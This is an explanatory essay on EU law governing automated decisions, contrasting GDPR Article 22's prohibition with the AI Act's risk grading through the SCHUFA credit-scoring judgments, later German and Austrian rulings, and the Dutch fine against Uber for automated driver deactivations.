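# Bright-line rights rules and graded risk assessment in governing AI decisions

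## What are a bright-line rule and a graded risk assessment?

Bright-line rules and graded risk assessment are two ways for law to limit the decisions that computer systems make, or help to make, about people. A bright-line rule forbids or requires something when specified conditions are met, without anyone weighing harms against benefits in the individual case. In a graded risk assessment, a legislature, a regulator or a company estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, assigns a risk level, and sets duties according to that level. The European Union uses both. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions made solely by machines. The AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk.

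Suppose a woman applies online for a €5,000 loan. A program scores her application, and the bank's website turns her down within seconds, without any employee opening the file. A lawyer who starts from Article 22 will ask whether a bank may make this kind of decision at all. The answer depends on whether a person had any real part in it, whether the refusal affects her seriously enough, and whether an exception applies. The program's accuracy hardly matters. An inspector who starts from the AI Act will examine the system rather than her case, asking how risky a program that scores borrowers is and whether the company that built it and the bank that uses it managed that risk as the law requires.

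The answers can differ. A carefully tested program can produce an unlawful refusal, and a refusal based on a badly tested program's output can satisfy Article 22 if a loan officer really did reconsider the file.

### Rules, standards, rights and risk

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule because the legislature decides in advance what drivers must do. "Drive safely" is a standard because a police officer or judge decides afterwards what safety required in the circumstances. The speed limit is over-inclusive because it prohibits conduct it has no reason to prohibit, such as a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road at dawn. It is also under-inclusive because it allows unsafe conduct, such as driving at 48 past a school in fog. A good officer applying "drive safely" would judge both cases correctly, but drivers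 could not know in advance exactly what the officer would require, and two officers might well disagree.

Article 22 has the same two weaknesses. It applies to solely automated decisions, which an organisation takes about a person without meaningful human involvement. Meaningful involvement means review by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. The rule therefore covers some decisions that a machine may make better than a person would. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, concede that automated systems can in principle be more accurate, faster and fairer than human beings, and see a conflict between that observation and the approach of EU data protection law. The rule also does not apply to a lender whose staff review each score conscientiously, even if the score itself is poor.

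Only part of the AI Act's graded risk assessment works like a standard, with somebody judging likelihood and severity. The legislature did much of the sorting itself by listing uses. A program that scores borrowers counts as high-risk because credit scoring is on the list, and nobody first estimates how dangerous a particular bank's program is. The developer makes case-by-case judgements afterwards, when it has to identify hazards, reduce them, and decide whether the residual risk (what remains after the protective measures) is acceptable.

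A right is a claim that one person holds against another, who owes a corresponding duty. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) contrast a rights-based approach, which sets rules that apply whatever the level of risk, with a risk-based approach, which adjusts the regulator's effort to that level. The AI Act, whose definitions are reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, but gives no formula for combining them.

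Suppose the bank's program wrongly refuses 200 of 10,000 applicants, where loan officers used to wrongly refuse 400. An assessor can fairly report that the risk has halved. But each of the 200 can still object that nobody at the bank considered her case. If applicants have a right to such consideration, that objection holds even though fewer people are wrongly refused.

Few rights are absolute, and courts use a proportionality test to decide how far someone may interfere with one. The interference must serve a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary, and strike a fair balance. Like risk assessment, this test involves weighing, but the judge starts from the right and requires whoever interferes with it to justify doing so. With a bright-line rule, the legislature has already done the weighing for all cases.

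### The two laws and who can use them

The GDPR governs what organisations may do with personal data. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed; in the example, the bank. Each member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent public body that investigates complaints, orders organisations to change or stop what they are doing, and imposes fines. Above the national courts stands the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg. It usually enters when a national judge, in the middle of a case, sends it a question about what EU law means, and courts throughout the Union must follow its answer. (In 2023 it read Article 22 broadly, in a case about credit scores.)

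The AI Act governs AI systems whether or not they handle personal data. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and less on the deployer, who uses it. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the Act's rules are binding, whereas most other initiatives consist of ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but many of its duties were set to start later. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal from November 2025 that is still pending, would amend the GDPR, including Article 22.

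The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives the woman with the refused loan more remedies. She can complain to the data protection authority, take the authority to court if it ignores her for three months, and sue the bank directly. The authority can also act without a complaint from her. For a breach of Article 22, it can fine the bank up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

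The AI Act relies mainly on the market surveillance authority, the kind of public body that checks products on sale. Article 85, in the text hosted by Digital Policy Alert, allows anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to this authority, which must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a seriously adverse decision about them. The Act has no counterpart to the GDPR's right to sue the organisation responsible, so an affected person who wants a court to overturn the refusal must base her claim on another law.

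### From the French ban of 1978 to Article 22

The restriction on automated decisions began in France as an outright ban, long before the GDPR. Early in 1974 the French press and public reacted angrily to SAFARI, a government project to use a single identifier for each person across all public files. The prime minister barred departments from linking more files without his permission, and the government appointed a commission to propose safeguards.

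The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found little actual harm to liberties but worried about the future. It observed that computers had a reputation for never being wrong, so their results would carry an authority that the people using them would usually have an interest in invoking. It did not object to a computer informing and preparing a decision, provided that a person then really exercised judgement. But it considered leaving the appraisal of human situations entirely to the machine an abdication (*démission*). One of its examples was a lender refusing a business owner credit after a computer had run a program the owner did not know on data he could not check.

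Parliament turned this into law. Article 2 of the law of January 1978, the final text of which is in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing any decision that appraises human conduct on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions of that kind could not rest on such processing alone. A judge therefore could not base a decision even partly on a computer-made profile, while a bank could use one if it also considered something else. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The law also created a supervisory authority, the CNIL, which began work on 5 December 1978, according to its *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* (1980).

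Hardly any other country followed until the European Community took up the idea in its first general data protection law. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) recounts that the European Commission justified its 1990 draft by a person's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to her. An institution that decided solely on her "data shadow" would take away her capacity to influence the outcome. A later Commission text gave a different reason, which concerned the decision-maker rather than the person affected. It returned to the French worry that the output of sophisticated software looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. In 1992 the Commission accepted that a bank might approve a loan by machine alone, but it wanted safeguards for applicants with a negative score, such as withholding the final answer until a person had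 studied the case.

Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995) was weaker than the French ban. It required member states to grant every person a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. Bygrave points out that a state could comply by letting people object, so a bank could keep deciding by machine as long as nobody did. On this reading, even a successful objection required the bank only to review its criteria critically, and it could then keep them. States could still prohibit such decisions by law, subject to the Directive's exceptions.

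The GDPR replaced the Directive with a law that applies directly in every member state. EU Monitor's *Protection of individuals with regard to the processing of personal data* (2012) reproduces the Commission's explanation that the new article in its draft builds on Article 15 of the Directive, with modifications and additional safeguards. Article 22 kept the wording "right not to be subject to" a decision, so people disagreed about whether it banned such decisions or only allowed people to object to them. The Court of Justice now treats it as a prohibition in principle. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a chapter that compares the two articles, finds the protection in Article 22 stronger on its face but then raises doubts about it.

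The stated reasons had also changed by 2016. *Recital 71*, DATUREX's copy of the explanatory paragraph that accompanies Article 22, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as its first example, followed by online recruitment without human intervention. It also calls for sound statistical procedures, correction of inaccurate data and prevention of discriminatory effects. These safeguards concern whether the machine decides correctly, whereas the French commission's objection would have applied even to a machine that was always right.

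### From product safety to the AI Act

Risk grading came to AI from the regulation of goods. In 1985 the governments of the European Community agreed on a "new approach" to product safety. Legislation would state essential requirements, technical standards would supply the detail, and the manufacturer would have to show that the product complied. The CE mark on a toy or a kettle is the manufacturer's declaration that it complies. From 1993 the law on medical devices added explicit risk classes. Manufacturers could generally certify low-risk devices such as walking frames themselves, but needed an outside body's approval for high-risk ones such as heart valves.

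The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act kept many of these mechanisms. Orwat and colleagues describe four categories in it, from prohibited practices to systems with no binding duties. The provider of a high-risk system would have to manage risks, document the system, arrange human oversight, assess conformity (usually by itself), attach the CE mark, and keep monitoring the system after sale. Authorities could demand data and source code, order corrections, or take the system off the market.

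Two arguments support grading. The first is that it keeps the burden off harmless systems and lets regulators spend their limited time on dangerous ones. The second, which seems stronger, is that a right someone has to invoke after the event is of little use to a person who never notices that anything went wrong. A refused loan applicant sees only her own result, so she does not know which factors counted against her or whether a neighbour with the same income got the loan. Orwat and colleagues regard the difficulty of detecting harm afterwards as one of the main reasons to prevent it beforehand.

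Orwat and colleagues also explain why it is awkward to transfer risk assessment from goods to rights. A safety engineer can count burns, but there is no agreed way to count injuries to dignity, and people disagree about what fairness in lending consists of. Somebody therefore has to choose a conception of fairness, a way of adding up unlike harms, and a level of harm to tolerate. The 2021 proposal left those choices to a range of actors, and they worry that choices made this way may lack democratic legitimacy.

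### Why neither law is a pure example

Article 22 is a less bright line than its place in this debate suggests, because several of its key words are open to interpretation. "Solely" also appears in Article 15, and Bygrave noted that it cannot mean there that no human had any part in the process, since people write the programs and the provision would then cover nothing. Deciding which effects are "significant" also takes judgement. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. To decide what is "necessary" or "suitable", a judge has to do some of the weighing that a bright-line rule is supposed to avoid.

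Other parts of the GDPR grade risk explicitly. Articles 24 and 25 require controllers to fit their protective measures to risks "of varying likelihood and severity", the same two factors as in the AI Act's definition. Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk, and expressly includes systematic automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions such as refusing a loan. The mixture of bans and graded risk dates back to the French law of 1978. Alongside its ban, that law had an Article 17 that allowed a simplified declaration for common kinds of processing that clearly threatened neither privacy nor liberties.

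Article 5 of the AI Act bans outright certain manipulative techniques, certain forms of social scoring and some uses of biometric identification. A provider cannot avoid these bans through better documentation or more testing. But applying them can still require judgement. One part of the social scoring ban applies only where the resulting treatment is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour or its gravity, so an authority has to judge proportionality before deciding whether the ban applies.

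## What counts as an automated decision, and what follows if it does?

Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies only when an organisation has made a decision about a person, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone. If any of the three conditions is not met, the rest of the GDPR still applies, but the organisation needs no exception under Article 22 and does not have to provide the article's special safeguards.

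The bank program's refusal of a €5,000 loan within seconds meets all three conditions. It is a decision, no employee took part in it, and Recital 71 names this kind of refusal. Legal effects are usually easy to recognise because they change somebody's rights or duties, as when an authority withdraws a benefit. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to identify, and the GDPR does not define "decision".

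It is harder to tell whether a decision is automated when two organisations share the work. Many lenders buy a score from a credit agency and then handle the application themselves. The agency can say that it only supplied a number, and the lender can say that its decision was not solely automated because an employee looked at the number and refused the loan. If both are right, the score may have determined the outcome in practice even though nobody made an automated decision in law.

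### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call the SCHUFA judgment. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) pointed out that the case was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

SCHUFA is a private German company that informs its clients about the creditworthiness of consumers. To score someone, it assigns them to a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes they will behave as that group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade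 secrets. It added that it only passed on information and that its clients made the actual decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges there noticed that she might be unable to get an explanation from either SCHUFA or the bank. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not taken the decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. So they asked the CJEU whether computing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding about a contract.

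The CJEU answered yes. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a score for how likely a person is to repay her debts, because Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone even if they have no legal effect, and a decision may include a "measure" under Recital 71. The Court dealt with "solely automated" in one paragraph, because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the Wiesbaden judges had described it as automated in their question. To assess the effect on the person, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. It concluded that a score with so large a role in lending at the very least affects the consumer significantly.

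The Court then agreed with the Wiesbaden judges that counting only the bank's act as the decision would leave a gap. Companies could circumvent Article 22 by splitting the work among themselves, and the applicant could not obtain an explanation from any of them.

Once the score itself counts as the decision, it is solely automated regardless of how many loan officers the bank employs, because nobody at SCHUFA sets scores by hand. The loan officers' work matters only when a judge asks how strongly the bank relies on the score. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from a London barristers' chambers, calls the word "solely" a long-standing concern. The SCHUFA judgment eased that concern for scores bought from outside, but the court did not need to decide how much a bank employee must do before a decision within the bank stops being solely automated.

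The same reasoning can apply well beyond credit. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner said on the day of the judgment that organisations often use AI systems to prepare decisions, as they do credit agencies. A company that sells rankings of job applicants is in much the same position as SCHUFA if employers interview only the top-ranked applicants.

### A prohibition or a right to object?

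The judgment also settled a long-standing dispute about the words "right not to be subject to". On one reading, these words gave people only a right to object, which in Bygrave's analysis was all that the 1995 Directive had required. This reading fits the position of Article 22, which directly follows the general right to object in Article 21 and belongs to a series of rights that people exercise themselves.

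The exceptions in Article 22 are evidence against reading it as only a right to object. One of them allows a solely automated decision if the person has explicitly consented, but a bank that could decide by machine until somebody objected would have no reason to ask for consent first. Article 22(3) also guarantees human intervention to people whose cases an organisation may decide automatically because a contract requires it or because they consented. If everyone else had only a right to object, they would have little more protection than these people, although the article is supposed to protect them better.

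The CJEU held in one sentence, without going through these arguments, that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle", which can be infringed even if the person affected does not invoke it. The court was following its Advocate General, the adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide. The ruling matters most for people who never learn that a machine rejected them. Because Article 22(1) is a prohibition rather than a right to object, their silence does not make the practice lawful. The bank must qualify for an exception before it starts, and a data protection authority can act even if no applicant has complained.

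The prohibition also burdens approvals, since nothing in the text exempts them, and a bank needs an exception even to grant a loan automatically. Under a right to object, the bank could grant the loan without an exception unless the applicant objected, and an applicant who gets her loan in seconds will rarely want to.

A credit agency whose scoring falls under Article 22 may compute the score only under one of three exceptions (contract, authorising law or explicit consent). It must tell people that it uses automated decision-making and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Where it relies on contract or consent, it must also let them obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether Germany's existing provision on scoring was an adequate authorising law, and warned that SCHUFA would automatically breach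 Article 22's prohibition if it was not. Datenschutz-Notizen reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority applied the prohibition to another agency, KSV1870, barring it from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without consent.

### How strong is "strongly"?

The SCHUFA test is harder to apply than the facts from Wiesbaden suggest. Whether a bank draws "strongly" on a score is a matter of degree, and refusal "in almost all cases" is near the top of the scale. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's threshold. If the bank refuses 990 of them, the judgment clearly covers the score. If loan officers telephone all 1,000 and refuse 700, it is hard to say whether the judgment applies. The Court named no percentage, and its wording varies. One paragraph says the bank draws "strongly" on the score, while another says the score plays a "determining role".

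A refusal rate is also imperfect evidence that a loan officer relied on the score. People with low scores often have unpaid debts or low incomes, which a careful officer would discover anyway. She might have refused 600 of those 700 applicants without seeing a score.

A gap remains if a bank feeds the score into its own program, together with income and rent, and lets that program refuse applicants without any employee involved. The bank is then taking solely automated decisions, so Article 22 applies to the bank whatever weight the score has. But if the score is only a minor input, the agency could say that nobody drew strongly on it. The applicant could ask the bank how its program works but would still not learn how the agency computed the score.

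The prohibition is therefore not a perfectly bright line, because a company cannot know in advance exactly how much reliance on a score is too much. Applying it still does not require a risk assessment. A judge who has to decide whether a bank draws strongly on a score asks how the bank reaches its decisions, not whether the score is accurate or its benefits outweigh the harm. If she finds strong reliance, the prohibition applies unless there is an exception.

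It is also unclear whose treatment counts. The CJEU looked at how banks generally treat people with low scores, but Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), required a finding about the individual. In that case, a mail-order company looked up a man's score in April 2019, and two years later he asked the credit agency for information about its processing. The lower court found that the company could automatically refuse payment by instalments or on invoice after a negative report, and considered this enough. The agency objected that it should not have to explain a score merely because the score might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, at some time".

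The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed with the agency in June 2026 and annulled the lower court's judgment. It held that the lower court had not established that anyone made a concrete decision about this man or how such a decision affected him, and that a mere possibility was not enough. The ruling concerned his right to an explanation and left open whether an authority could stop a scoring practice based on how an agency's clients generally behave.

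### What can a credit agency know about its clients?

Credit agencies have a serious objection to this. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that any harm to the consumer comes from the independent decisions of whoever uses the score. Suppose an agency sells identical scores to two banks, one that refuses everybody below a threshold and one that uses low scores only to select applications for closer review. The agency performs the same calculation for both, but the prohibition covers it for the first bank and probably not for the second, because of how each bank uses the score, which the agency does not control.

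German appeal courts were receptive to the practical side of this objection. In *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025), a notice setting out its view of an appeal, the Higher Regional Court of Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg) took the view that a person who alleges an unlawful automated decision has to prove it. The agency does not have to describe how its clients decide, because it knows no more about that than the claimant does. Three weeks later, the Higher Regional Court of Munich (OLG München) took a similar line in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), requiring claimants who want to stop an agency from scoring them to show a decision that rested substantially on the score.

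But an agency's ignorance is partly its own choice. It selects its clients, and its contracts could require them to report how often they depart from its scores, or to have an employee with real authority reconsider every low one. The GDPR already requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance with its basic principles, as the CJEU noted in the SCHUFA judgment. A rejected applicant has no such means of finding out how a client uses the scores. This is a good reply to the claim that agencies cannot know, but it is weaker where a client breaks its promise, because the agency would then have infringed a prohibition through someone else's conduct.

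### What an explanation must contain

When Article 22 does apply, the person may ask how the machine reached its result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU set out what explanation the person should receive. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for an explanation, the company said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found the opposite.

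CK won before the data protection authority and, in 2019, before the Federal Administrative Court. The company then provided nothing new, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that CK had already received enough information. CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna court appointed an expert. The expert wanted the company to hand over the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check that this information was true, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule over twelve months.

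The CJEU reasoned that a person cannot sensibly exercise her right to contest an automated decision unless she understands the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, however complex the system is. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not use either. The Court suggested that in CK's case it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An applicant might learn, for instance, that she would have passed if she had not left an invoice unpaid last spring. The company also had to explain how it had obtained the actual result when its account of equal weighting pointed to a different one.

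Companies often answer such requests by invoking trade secrets, as SCHUFA had done with OQ. Austrian law supported them by generally excluding access where disclosure would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers information secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides whether she may see all of it or only part. The weighing should not leave her with nothing. A judge must therefore consider proportionality when deciding how much of the method to reveal, though not when applying the prohibition.

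National bodies took up the judgment quickly. Within two weeks, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about it. In Germany, the Bavarian regional court LG Bayreuth (*Endurteil v. 29.04.2025*, 2025) required a credit agency to explain which data had influenced a score, how, and with what weight. The court also accepted that a person may claim damages for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque processing can cause.

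### The German rulings of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, decided four cases about how an applicant proves that a score was decisive and what the agency then owes her. The lawyer Pfitzer describes the leading case in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026). In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a letter listing all the scores for him that it had given its clients over the past year. Its estimates of how likely he was to meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in replies to the same bank, and the letter did not explain why. A court in Chemnitz rejected his claim to an explanation of the calculation, but the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to give him part of what he wanted.

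SCHUFA appealed and formally won. The Bundesgerichtshof sent all four cases back to Dresden because the judges there had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had affected the claimants. It held that calculating a score is a solely automated decision, even before the agency sends the score to anyone. But the decision significantly affects a person only if a third party bases its own decision about a contract substantially on that score. This probably excludes SCHUFA's "base score", which the company says it calculates only for the consumer's own information. The Dresden court now has to establish whether that is correct.

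The court made the rest much easier to prove. A claimant has to show that the agency sent a score to a company and that she suffered an adverse decision about a contract at around the same time. A court will then presume that the decision rested substantially on the score, and the agency has to cast doubt on that presumption. The judges reasoned that the right would otherwise be worthless in practice, because none of the three parties has all the information. Pfitzer notes that the judges expressly departed from six appeal courts, including Nuremberg and Munich. They were also not persuaded by the argument that German banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness for themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight bank employees give the score in practice.

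For applicants, this presumption largely resolves the vagueness of "strongly", because nobody has to measure how much a bank relied on the score in the typical case where a refusal follows it. The presumption will sometimes be wrong, as when the bank would have refused the loan anyway, and the agency then needs help from the bank, its client, to show that.

If the presumption holds, SCHUFA's 2023 letter was inadequate. It listed types of data, such as past payment problems or the length of the credit history, and rated each on a scale from "++" downwards. The court wants SCHUFA to explain what criteria it uses for those ratings and how it weighs the types of data against each other. SCHUFA must also address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, emphasises that SCHUFA cannot refuse to explain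 simply by calling its method a business secret.

The Dresden court had also ordered SCHUFA to explain how meaningful the man's score was. The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed, because the right of access does not cover whether a scoring model is scientifically sound. A rejected applicant can therefore learn that a short credit history counted heavily against her, but she cannot use this right to demand evidence that people with short histories default more often.

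Hubrig (2026) argues in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that people in digital-policy circles were wrong to dismiss the rulings because SCHUFA was already replacing its old scoring model. She welcomes the presumption, with which the court connects a refusal to the score sent out before it. But she objects that people get an explanation only after the loan has fallen through or the flat has gone to someone else. In her view, this reduces a tool of self-determination to a way of limiting damage afterwards.

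The criticism has force because the GDPR says that a controller owes information about the logic involved "at least" where automated decision-making under Article 22 takes place, which sounds like a minimum. But the CJEU tied the explanation mainly to the right to contest a decision, and a person who is not yet the subject of a decision has nothing to contest. She can still obtain the data and scores an agency holds about her under the general right of access. However, she cannot find out before she applies which entries she should correct or improve.

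### When is a refusal serious enough?

None of these judgments defines how serious a refusal has to be. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU explained what follows from an automated decision without examining whether losing a €10 phone contract is significant. Another Austrian case raises that question directly. The consumer association VKI sued the online retailer Universal Versand. The appeal court in Linz upheld the first judgment in November 2024, and VKI took the case to the Supreme Court. The order for reference, *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing van 13. 8. 2025* in its Dutch version (2025), brought the dispute to the CJEU as Case C-568/25.

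The EU's top court must decide whether a shop makes an automated decision under Article 22 when it automatically withholds payment options such as "buy now, pay later" because of a credit rating, according to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025). CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court asks EU's top court to clarify rules* identifies the central issue as how significant the effect on consumers is. The case was still pending when MLex reported on it in November 2025.

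The retailer can plausibly argue that a customer who is refused instalments for a washing machine can still pay at once or try another shop. OLG Nürnberg's approach would help the retailer, since the court asks, among other things, whether the person cannot get the service elsewhere even on clearly worse terms. But a customer without the money cannot pay at once, and other shops may buy the same score from the same agency. A series of refusals that each look trivial can then shut her out of instalment credit altogether.

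Westphal (2025), in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring*, expects the CJEU's ruling to matter for automated credit checks and online payment options generally. If the court finds the effect significant, every shop that runs such a check without human involvement will need one of the exceptions in Article 22. If it does not, shops may keep refusing instalments automatically, and customers will have no right under Article 22 to have a person review their case.

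## Where have data protection authorities and national courts drawn the line?

In most of the credit cases, one company computes a score and another acts on it. When a single company does both, nobody disputes who took the decision, so the argument is about whether any employee took part and whether what they did could have changed the outcome. Some of the clearest examples come from ride-hailing and food-delivery companies, because their software assigns work to drivers and couriers, rates them and can lock them out of the app.

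### The Uber fine

Uber drivers whose accounts are deactivated cannot accept rides or earn money through Uber. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud. The software also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and removed them permanently if their ratings stayed low. The European Data Protection Board, through which national authorities coordinate their work, summarizes these findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples of what the software treated as suspected fraud: taking unnecessary detours to inflate a fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

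The case began in France, where a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French authority on behalf of 171 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the organisation filed the complaint in 2020 and added to it in 2021. Under the GDPR, the authority of the country where a company has its main European establishment leads a cross-border case. Uber's is in Amsterdam, so the AP investigated, and the French authority helped to examine the evidence and the draft decision.

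The same complaint had already led to two fines. The AP fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data to the United States. It dealt with the automated deactivations last, fining Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced four days later.

The reasoning on Article 22 is short because the facts, as the AP found them, left little to interpret. Deactivating an account is a decision about a driver, and it affects him significantly because he loses income. The CNIL reports that the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in how Uber took these decisions, so the AP did not have to say how much an employee must do. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) quotes the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying, "These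 decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

The second infringement was of Article 13, which requires a controller to tell people about automated decision-making when it collects their data. The AP found that Uber had not told drivers enough. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) points out that the two infringements reinforce each other, because a driver who does not know that a machine suspended him will struggle to contest the suspension.

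### Uber's defence

Uber disputes part of the facts. Sterling reports its position that it never automated a permanent deactivation, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. The first point contradicts the AP's finding about drivers with persistently low ratings, and a court will have to settle it on the evidence. (Uber's position is not entirely clear from the press. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, paraphrases the company as saying that it *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently by automated means alone, which would suggest that it once did.)

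The second point, that the suspensions were brief, is more a legal argument than a factual one. Calling them brief does not deny that software imposed them, and it helps Uber only if a brief suspension is not serious enough to fall under Article 22. That seems arguable for a driver locked out for twenty minutes on a quiet afternoon, but much less so for one who loses a weekend's work. The published summaries do not include the length of the suspensions, so it is hard to tell how much this argument could help Uber on appeal.

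Uber also says that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension, and that the practices covered by the decision ended years ago. The AP agrees that the infringements have stopped, but that does not make the earlier suspensions lawful. A decision taken by software alone is still automated even if the driver can dispute it afterwards. Under Article 22, the chance to dispute a decision is an additional safeguard when an exception applies, not an exception in itself.

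Finally, Uber calls the fine disproportionate because so few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That count covers only one year of the period and leaves out drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, who may well be the larger group. Dividing the fine by 126 therefore gives a figure per driver, about €6.5 million, that is too high. According to PPC Land, the AP has not published its own count, so nobody outside the case can say how many drivers the fine relates to.

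Uber has appealed, and in October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that the courts had not made a final decision. Uber is also contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers.

### Two reviewers in Kraków

On 4 April 2023, three years before the fine, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with the harder situation, in which employees did take part. It gave three linked judgments, two about Uber and one about its competitor Ola Cabs. The claimants, drivers from Britain and one from Portugal, had the support of a union and of Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain data about themselves.

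One of the judgments concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports how Uber described its procedure. Software first applied dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision, and both had to agree. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

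This procedure is serious on paper, and in March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted it and ruled against the drivers. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the judges relied on Uber's explanation, including the requirement of unanimity, to find meaningful human intervention.

Three of the four drivers won on appeal. The Court of Appeal started from Uber's privacy statement, which said that the company used automated decision-making to deactivate users who had engaged in fraud. It then looked for signs that the reviewers had done something in these particular cases, and found hardly any. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, notes that Uber's messages to the drivers were very general and named no specific conduct. The risk team worked in Kraków, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or asked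 for their side. According to a statement from the drivers' side in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam*, Uber had also not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. The court concluded that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", and that Uber had therefore taken solely automated decisions in breach of Article 22.

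The remaining driver lost, and his case is the clearest example of a court holding that Article 22 did not apply. Uber had told him what behaviour led to the deactivation. It also said it had interviewed him beforehand, which he did not dispute. The court therefore found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

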